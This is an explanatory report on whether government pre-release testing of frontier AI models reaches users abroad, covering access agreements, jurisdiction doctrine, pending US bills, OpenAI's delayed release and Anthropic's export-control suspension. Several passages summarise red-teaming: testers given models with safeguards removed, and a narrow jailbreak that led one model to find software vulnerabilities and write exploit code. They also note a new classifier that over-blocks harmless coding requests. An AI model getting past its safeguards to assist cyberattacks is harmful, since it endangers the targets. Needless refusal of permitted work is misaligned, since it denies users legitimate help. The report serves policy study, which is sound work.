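# Can a state's testing of unreleased AI models bind or affect products used abroad?

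## Testing access before release, and how a state's law can reach abroad

Several governments now test large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, before companies release them to customers. The testers look mostly for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. American and British testers get access by agreement with the companies, while in the European Union a statute backs the demand for evaluation.

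An AI model is tested in one country and then serves users in many others, often from the same servers, and most of those users' governments have never examined it. Whether the testing state can influence what those users get depends partly on law and partly on how companies run their business, so this section distinguishes between binding a product and affecting it. A state's measure *binds* a product abroad when it creates a legal duty about that product, for instance by forbidding the developer to supply it there. The measure *affects* the product when it changes what the developer offers there without creating such a duty. The home state is where the developer has its seat and normally keeps the model. A state of use is any state where the model has customers or users.

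### The testers and their agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, under its original name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed memoranda with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute would return feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

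On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the two it already had. NIST's announcement that day, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI had already renegotiated the two older agreements to fit new directives from the commerce secretary, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that both continue under updated memoranda. NIST lists the purposes as information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding within government of what the models can do. None of these purposes obliges a company to wait for a test result or act on it.

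The full terms are hard to check. Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed details of the new agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In November, the White House declined to give a nonprofit group key documents on a related scheme, the voluntary testing framework that followed a June 2026 executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Most of what outsiders know about the arrangements therefore comes from press releases and the companies.

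Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work to CAISI, whose $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AISI says it works with developers to help governments understand the risks and to help the developers make their systems more secure. Its testing also depends on developers' consent. Anthropic did not give AISI access to its model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later review can still find problems, but only after the company has launched the model. The US government had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, but dropped the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

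The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), regulators applying the Act presume that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and its developer then takes on extra duties. A code of practice gives the details, and companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to such models.

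### What the testers receive

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides testers' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to train it further on the tester's own data. With white-box access, the tester can inspect and alter the whole system.

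A developer can give deep access to a model without handing over its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run a copy of the model. Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud provider, and the user reaches the model over the internet. Charnock and colleagues note that developers can offer some white-box inspection this way.

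Whether a model is hosted or open-weight matters more for a test's reach across borders than how deep the test goes. The developer of a hosted model can alter it, restrict it or switch it off for anyone, including the government. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute between the company and the administration over export controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so it cannot withdraw the model in the same way. The White House told developers in August 2026 that its testing programme would leave out open-weight models.

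Testers also often work with models that differ from the products customers buy. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that its staff can learn what a model can do once its protections fail. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range from unprotected to fully protected versions, along with live scores from the filters that block harmful requests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists comparable material given to AISI, including unreleased prototypes of safeguards, a version of the model with certain guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the internal systems that monitor use. A worrying result from a version with weakened safeguards shows how much depends on those safeguards, but not whether a customer abroad could get the same result from the finished product.

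CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across the government. Defense One suggests that access for the NSA could mean using a company's own service or running a version of the model inside a government system. NIST's announcement leaves open whether a company places a copy of the model's weights on government machines.

Testers also have little time. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less testers can often find only the obvious weaknesses. If testing runs longer, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one tested.

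### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers call a state's legal authority its jurisdiction, and distinguish the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. A state can pass a law about what a foreign company does abroad, but its inspectors cannot enter a foreign data centre unless the other state agrees.

The classic authority is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided in 1927. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with the Turkish coal ship *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, ashore to give evidence and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of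 22 pounds. France objected that only the state whose flag a ship flies may prosecute its officers for a collision.

The Court ruled for Turkey. In the passage that *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* reproduces, the judges held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless custom or a treaty allows it. They added that this does not stop a state from applying its law at home to acts that took place abroad. Turkey had made the arrest in a Turkish port, so it had not enforced its law in French territory.

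The judges were evenly split, and the president's casting vote decided the case. In *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, Loder attacked the idea behind the Turkish defence, that international law allows states to do anything a treaty or custom does not forbid. Lawyers now call this the Lotus rule, and *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law* (2021), a law-review essay, is one of many attempts to work out how much of it still applies.

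In practice, a state that legislates for conduct abroad usually points to some link with itself. The oldest link is territory, where the act, person or property is inside the state's borders. The second is nationality, which also covers companies that have their legal seat in the state. *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), from the yearbook of the UN's International Law Commission, describes jurisdiction as traditionally limited to a state's territory, with an exception for its nationals abroad. It adds that states now exercise jurisdiction beyond their borders much more often, partly because of multinational corporations. The third link is effects, where someone acts abroad and causes harm inside the state. The *Lotus* judges reasoned partly in this way, treating the deaths on a Turkish ship as though they had happened in Turkey. Effects are the most disputed of the three, partly because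 nearly anything on the internet has some effect nearly everywhere.

For a hosted model, these rules favour the developer's home state. It can claim jurisdiction on grounds of both territory and nationality, and its courts can usually reach the developer's staff, money and servers. A state where the model is used can claim jurisdiction on grounds of territory, because the sale happens there, and effects, because the harm happens there. Its power to make rules may be just as strong in law, but it can enforce them only against what the developer keeps inside its borders, or by shutting the product out.

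Home states may also resist foreign regulation. The listed tasks of CAISI, which took the name CAISSI in 2026, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

### Three questions that often run together

Pre-release testing raises three separate questions: whether the developer must allow testing, whether the tester can stop a release, and whether a stop extends to users abroad. A yes to any one of them doesn't settle the other two, though people who argue about pre-release testing often treat them as one question.

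Neither the United States nor Britain requires companies to allow testing. The June 2026 US executive order, which provides for up to 30 days of government access to qualifying models, is also voluntary, and Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 shows that a company can exclude a tester. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act requires high-risk general-purpose models to be evaluated.

CAISI's agreements, as NIST describes them, do not include the power to stop a release. According to NIST, CAISI's predecessor and AISI jointly tested OpenAI's model o1 and gave the company their findings before the public release, but OpenAI still decided whether to go ahead. The state that runs the testing body may have stronger powers. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and also administers most US export controls, so a company that lets CAISI test its models is dealing with a department that can, under separate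 law, restrict what the company supplies abroad. The agreements do not settle whether test results feed into those decisions, which is a matter of policy.

Governments can also delay a release without using legal power. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI postponed the public release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request and first offered it to a small set of government-approved customers. The public release followed in July 2026. Although the request was not binding, it delayed access in every country where OpenAI would otherwise have launched, including Canada and Japan.

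The reach of a government order blocking a model depends on the order's wording and on where the model's weights are. A government might ban only domestic release or only exports.

### Four routes across a border

Suppose a company in state A trains a model called Heron and runs it on servers there. The company has a sales office in state B, where several hospitals use Heron. In state C it has only customers, who pay online by card. Before release, A's testers discover that a patient attacker can get around Heron's safeguards against helping with computer break-ins.

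A's government might respond by legally ordering the developer not to supply Heron outside A. The order binds the developer because it creates a legal duty about the product in B and C, and A can punish a breach. The hospitals in B have no legal duty to A, but they lose access to Heron. B could issue its own order and enforce it against the developer's sales office there. C could issue the same order but would have nobody in the country to serve it on, so it would have to block the service on its networks or forbid its residents to use it. If the developer had already published Heron's weights, A's order would not affect the copies running in B and C.

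B could also set a condition of sale, such as letting hospitals buy only models whose developers have fixed the weaknesses that testers found. The condition would bind what the company sells in B, but it would create no duty about what it sells in C, even if C's government wants the same protection. Governments also set conditions as buyers. Federal agencies in the United States, for example, got GPT-5.6 through a version of OpenAI's business service cleared under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud products.

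A state's condition can also reach customers abroad through a contract. Suppose A allows foreign sales only if the company checks its customers' identities. The company then writes identity checks into its terms of service, and a customer in C who clicks "accept" takes on a duty to the company because of A's rule.

Suppose instead that A issues no order and sets no condition. The testers tell the company what they found, and the company repairs the safeguard. Since everyone uses the same Heron on the same servers, the repair reaches B and C at the same moment, so the testing affects users abroad without binding anyone. There is decent evidence that this happens. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. (CAISI had early access, but it attacked the released version, so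 this is only partly a case of pre-release testing.) AISI's work on safeguards against biological misuse produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to product changes. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found a general way past them.

Both accounts come from the companies, which published them on the same day and had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. Neither account breaks down the changes by country. Still, the repairs are specific, and a company that hosts its own product has little reason to leave a known security hole open for users abroad. Testing can also lead to changes that users abroad would not have chosen. If A's officials persuade the company to make Heron refuse a wide class of security questions, the hospital technicians in B lose those answers too, even though B's government had no part in the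 discussion.

A can also publish what it found. Buyers in C may then delay a purchase or ask the company for proof that it fixed the problem, and C's regulator gets results from a test it could not have run itself. A needs no power over the developer to publish, so this is the only one of these routes that works equally well for a foreign open-weight model. CAISI, for example, has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. But this route works only if the tester is willing to publish. The two institutes issued a technical report on o1. By August 2026, according to ABC News, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped making such reports public, and in November it had still not resumed.

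## The view that access agreements bind only the companies that sign them

A government can publish test results without having power over anyone, but it needs such power to keep a model from customers. On the narrowest view of American testing, the access agreements behind it don't provide that power. An access agreement is a promise that one company makes to one government, so it doesn't commit a foreign hospital that buys the model or a local firm that resells it. The CAISI memoranda are not legally binding even on the companies that signed them, so "bind" overstates their effect.

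Some lawyers who advise AI companies read the newer federal scheme in much the same way. In a client note, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), Latham & Watkins found no mandatory obligation on developers in the order that created the scheme. The order is short, and the case for a narrow reach rests largely on its wording.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

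President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns the defence of American computer networks, and only section 3 deals with testing.

That section gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations and to set a threshold on it. The NSA's director designates models above the threshold as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model's usefulness for making a biological weapon does not count towards the threshold.

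Because the benchmark is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria are public. A foreign buyer has no way to ask.

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". News reports often got this wrong. California Insider, for example, described a review 30 days before "a full public release", but as Latham & Watkins pointed out, the 30 days run before the earlier release to partners. Release under the order therefore has three stages: the government has the model for at most 30 days, then a group of organisations that the company and the government choose together, and then everyone else. The order doesn't limit how long the second stage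 can last, so a customer in Canada could wait more than 30 days.

The narrow view relies most on section 3(c), which bars reading section 3 as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing an AI model. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support one and the courts would quickly have stopped it. Section 3 also contains nothing about exports or foreign customers.

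All of this correctly describes section 3, but section 5 preserves the powers federal agencies already have under other laws. The disclaimer therefore prevents section 3 from creating a licensing power but leaves existing ones in place, such as export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that a person could enforce in court against the government, so a company or a customer abroad that thought officials were running a licensing system in defiance of section 3(c) could not sue under that clause.

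### How American courts read a statute that is silent about other countries

A statute could grant the power that the order lacks. Even then, American courts would presume that the statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise, a rule known as the presumption against extraterritoriality.

The modern version comes from *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York, alleging fraud that took place partly at a mortgage company in Florida. The Supreme Court ruled against them. The securities statute contained no clear indication that it applied abroad, and it regulated the purchase and sale of securities in the United States. The statute did not cover the investors' claim, even if the deception happened in Florida, because they had bought their shares elsewhere.

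In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court set out a two-step method. A judge first asks whether the statute clearly and affirmatively indicates that it applies abroad. If it does not, the judge identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct it is meant to regulate or the interests it is meant to protect, and asks where the conduct relevant to that focus took place. If that was in the United States, the statute applies, even if other conduct took place abroad. The Court made the second step stricter in *Abitron Austria v. Hetronic International* (2023). Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for heavy machinery, had won about $96 million over the use of its trademarks, mostly on products sold outside the United States. The Court sent the case back, holding that only use of the marks in American commerce counted and that confusion among American customers could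 not make up for foreign use.

Suppose Congress forbids the "release" of a covered model until it has passed federal testing, and says nothing about sales abroad. A California developer's model fails the test, and the developer offers it only to Canadians, from servers in Oregon. Because nothing in the statute indicates that it applies abroad, the outcome depends on the statute's focus. If the focus is the developer's act of releasing the model, that act happened in California, and the developer can't offer the model to Canadians until it passes. If the focus is the sale to a customer, as in *Morrison*, the relevant conduct arguably happened in Canada, and the developer may go ahead.

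The wider reading has some support in *WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical* (2018), which concerned a patent provision on supplying components from the United States. The Court treated the act of supplying them as domestic conduct and allowed damages for contracts lost abroad. Hosting a model in Oregon for Canadian customers looks much like supplying components from the United States. A French laboratory selling only in Europe would be outside the statute on either reading. The presumption therefore gives strong protection to foreign developers' sales outside the United States, but much less certain protection to American developers' sales there.

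Congress can also remove the doubt by adding a few words to the statute. Less than a month after *Morrison*, it passed a provision intended to give the government's own securities-fraud cases a wider reach abroad.

### The release of GPT-5.6

The presumption limits statutes but not requests, and in June 2026 a request was enough to get OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Two White House offices made the request while officials were still building the framework that the order called for, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

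On 26 June OpenAI opened its preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process keeps the best tools from, among others, "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which followed that month.

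The request thus affected products abroad without binding them. Foreign users waited about two weeks longer for a product they had never had. However, the restriction applied to all three sizes of GPT-5.6, not only the one that worried officials. It also delayed Terra, which roughly matched OpenAI's previous model at half the price, and Luna, which was cheaper still.

Two weeks may matter more to security teams. OpenAI judged the largest version, Sol, better at finding and repairing software flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, so companies in the preview could start checking their own systems while others waited. Those companies appeared to be American, according to *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. OpenAI also used the preview to test its safeguards, and users abroad presumably benefited from any repairs.

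Customers abroad had no say in the delay. A bank in Toronto, for example, could not have appealed, because there was no formal decision to appeal against. It also could not have found out what officials required of the model before they would agree to a launch.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Several critics think "voluntary" no longer describes these arrangements. Adam Conner makes the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and indicates when the public may have it. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the government had also shown what it could do to a company that lacked its approval, when the export directive forced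 Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note.

Commentators across party lines describe the system as one of approval or licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation essay, published on the day of the preview, called it an involuntary preapproval regime, as its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, discussed the questions the system leaves open and used the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in its title. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained to Politico of an opaque, "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved.

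Proponents of this view reply that a company can still refuse. Declining a request carries no penalty, and a government that wanted to compel compliance would have to use a legal power, subject to whatever limits and court review applied to it. OpenAI described its case as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's case, in which the company disputed the order and had to comply anyway. On this account, OpenAI made a commercial decision to accept the two weeks because it wanted good relations with the administration while the rules were being written.

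Companies are legally free to refuse, but how useful that freedom is depends on what they expect to happen if they do. OpenAI's explanation of the limited preview of GPT-5.6 supports the critics. It called the preview the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it did not believe it could simply launch to everyone on 26 June. Still, one company's compliance is weak evidence of what would have happened if it had refused. A developer that turned down a request and launched anyway would provide better evidence.

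If the critics are right, then oddly the scheme with the weakest legal basis had a wider practical reach abroad for those two weeks than a licensing statute might have had. A court would ask whether a statute's text covered sales in Canada. The informal request avoided that question and took effect wherever OpenAI would have launched.

In early August, the administration reportedly finished the written framework meant to replace such improvisation, but it has not published it. Outsiders know that the framework excludes open-weight models, but little else. They do not know whether a foreign organisation can be a trusted partner, how long the partner stage may last, or whether anything happens if a developer declines to take part. According to Conner, several senators have written to ask for details.

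Companies made further promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). In November, the law firm Arnold & Porter described the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These promises also concern how a company runs itself, and the accord's known terms put no duty on anyone abroad.

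### The three bills before Congress

Congress could turn this arrangement into law, and as of early December 2026 it had three serious proposals for doing so. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Stage | Who would test | Power over a release |
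|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July version in House committees; revised version in November | Independent organisations | Emergency orders, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December | Independent organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from three House members | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release |

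The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "in interstate or foreign commerce". Foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries, so the wording covers an American developer's sale to a Canadian hospital. Yet the securities statute in *Morrison* also mentioned foreign commerce, and the Court held that such a general reference does not overcome the presumption against applying U.S. statutes abroad. The better argument for reaching the Canadian sale is that "deploy" describes something the developer does, and an American developer does it mostly in the United States.

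Foreign developers can fall within the same definitions. A "frontier developer" is any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a large enough model. It need not be American, so a Chinese laboratory with customers in Texas would seem to qualify. But many of the bill's duties apply only to developers that have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The spending counts only if it was "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". A laboratory that trains its models in China and pays Chinese staff and suppliers could argue that most of its budget does not count.

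The July bill would also change how the federal government stops a model in an emergency. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, the commerce secretary would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing if the developer requested one, and a federal court in Washington could review the order. Breaking it could cost $10 million per violation per day. Such an order would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would seem to rule out an export directive issued for the same reason, and users abroad would at least have a public legal process to watch. It might not rule out a quiet request, since a company that agrees to one is restricting itself. Trahan's November revision may alter some of this. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported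 that the revision sets a federal minimum for AI legislation and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves.

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Their comparison does not cover releases abroad or foreign developers. Whether a licensing law affects products used abroad depends on how it defines a release. If a release means a launch anywhere, an American company could not sell an unapproved model in Canada. If it means only a launch in the United States, the company could launch the model in Canada before American regulators had approved it.

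The SAFE AI Act depends less on that question because much of it applies before any sale. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it, even internally, and CAISI could require limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. A model held back at that stage reaches no users at home or abroad, and a court could easily classify the regulated conduct as domestic. The same design works badly for foreign developers, since American evaluators cannot work inside a laboratory in Hangzhou without China's consent.

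The bill's sponsors have promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency authority would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Whether a victim in another country could sue under that provision may depend on the wording of the final text. In *RJR Nabisco*, the Court held that private plaintiffs under the racketeering statute must show an injury suffered in the United States, even though parts of that statute apply abroad. If the liability clause does not address injuries abroad, the Toronto bank could therefore have no claim in an American court, even if the model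 that broke into its systems ran on servers in Oregon.

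## The view that a developer's home state can control use worldwide

A second view holds that a testing state's reach depends much more on its ordinary power over companies than on access agreements. The United States needs no authority over the Toronto bank, because it can fine the developer or prosecute the people who run it. An American official could end the bank's access to its AI model with a single letter to the developer, even though an American court might refuse to hear the bank's case.

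Hosting makes this power unusually strong. If a state bans exports of a drug, pharmacies abroad can keep selling their stock. A hosted model leaves no stock abroad, so users everywhere lose access as soon as the developer shuts it off. Some servers may be in other countries, but the company can switch them off from home, so the home state never exercises its power in another state's territory, in the terms of the *Lotus* judgment.

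There is also a safety argument for the view. A model that helps people break into computer networks is dangerous wherever the attacker is. A state can ban such a model from its own market, but it can't stop someone in a third country from using the model to attack its hospitals. Only the developer's home state can cut off the supply to everyone. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the legal argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that they exist to govern "dual-use" capabilities, useful to civilians and armies alike, such as advanced AI models.

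Even Anthropic accepts much of this view. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) quotes an early June 2026 essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessment had found unacceptably risky. Days later, the government blocked two of Anthropic's models.

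### The letter and the shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of the abilities the safeguards block.

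Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a narrower way past the safeguards. In their tests, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of the researchers' report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence from his department. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. This account comes from Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, and was carried in News Times' *Lutnick's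 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Users abroad lost a product that had been on sale for three days, and the EU lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it earlier that month after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

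### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it refused. Sacks thought the weakness gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

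Under Secretary Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also defended the order before Congress. Members asked about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, which Kessler would not confirm. According to S&P Global, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread.

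Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. When it later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company argued that applying this standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in a statute.

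Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic described what this bypass had produced, and if its tests were fair, its comparison with other models is strong evidence on that point. The government was worried about what a bypass might produce next. It had some reason to worry, because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, and Anthropic itself rates Mythos above every other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

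Critics also suspected a political motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked why the government had not restricted other models that responded to the same technique. The GPT-5.6 episode two weeks later complicates this suspicion, because officials were also worried about OpenAI's cyber capabilities. However, they only made a request to OpenAI, after giving Anthropic an order. If Sacks's account is right, this difference has a non-political explanation, which is that Anthropic had first received a request and turned it down. That would also cast doubt on the idea that companies can freely decline such requests.

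The access agreements do not settle whether test results feed into export decisions, but Kessler's testimony suggests a link between the testers and the export controllers. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler answered that this work is done elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If that is correct, the department restricted a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated highly, though Anthropic has given the only public account of their opinion.

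### From exemption to withdrawal

Lutnick wrote in a second letter on 26 June that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. A French engineer in Chicago whose employer was on the list could therefore use Mythos again, but the engineer's former colleagues in Lyon could not.

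Fable stayed under control, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos. The government evidently cared about who the users were as well as how well the model was protected. Fable was open to anyone, while Mythos had a short list of known users, which Lutnick reserved the right to change "at any time".

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that a product reaches someone the government wants to keep it from. The announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also ended the licence requirement for foreigners inside the United States. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In a post reported by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

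By then Anthropic had changed the product by adding a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The company also promised designated government partners expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with the evaluators, and a share of its computing power for government testing.

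While the June letter stood, it bound what Anthropic supplied abroad. Lutnick's withdrawal of the letter ended that duty, but some effects continued. A programmer in Nairobi, for example, now works with the stricter filter and its false alarms. Mythos 5 at first returned only to American organisations, although exporting it no longer required a licence, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about adding international partners. The order also led to more pre-release testing. On the public record, the order was triggered by a private company's report, not by the government's testing of Fable's safeguards before launch.

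### A letter to one company

The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. BIS can do this immediately, without first publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often ahead of a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the chip designer Nvidia received letters about its sales to China as recently as 2025. However, no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

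Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm note, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under the Act. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

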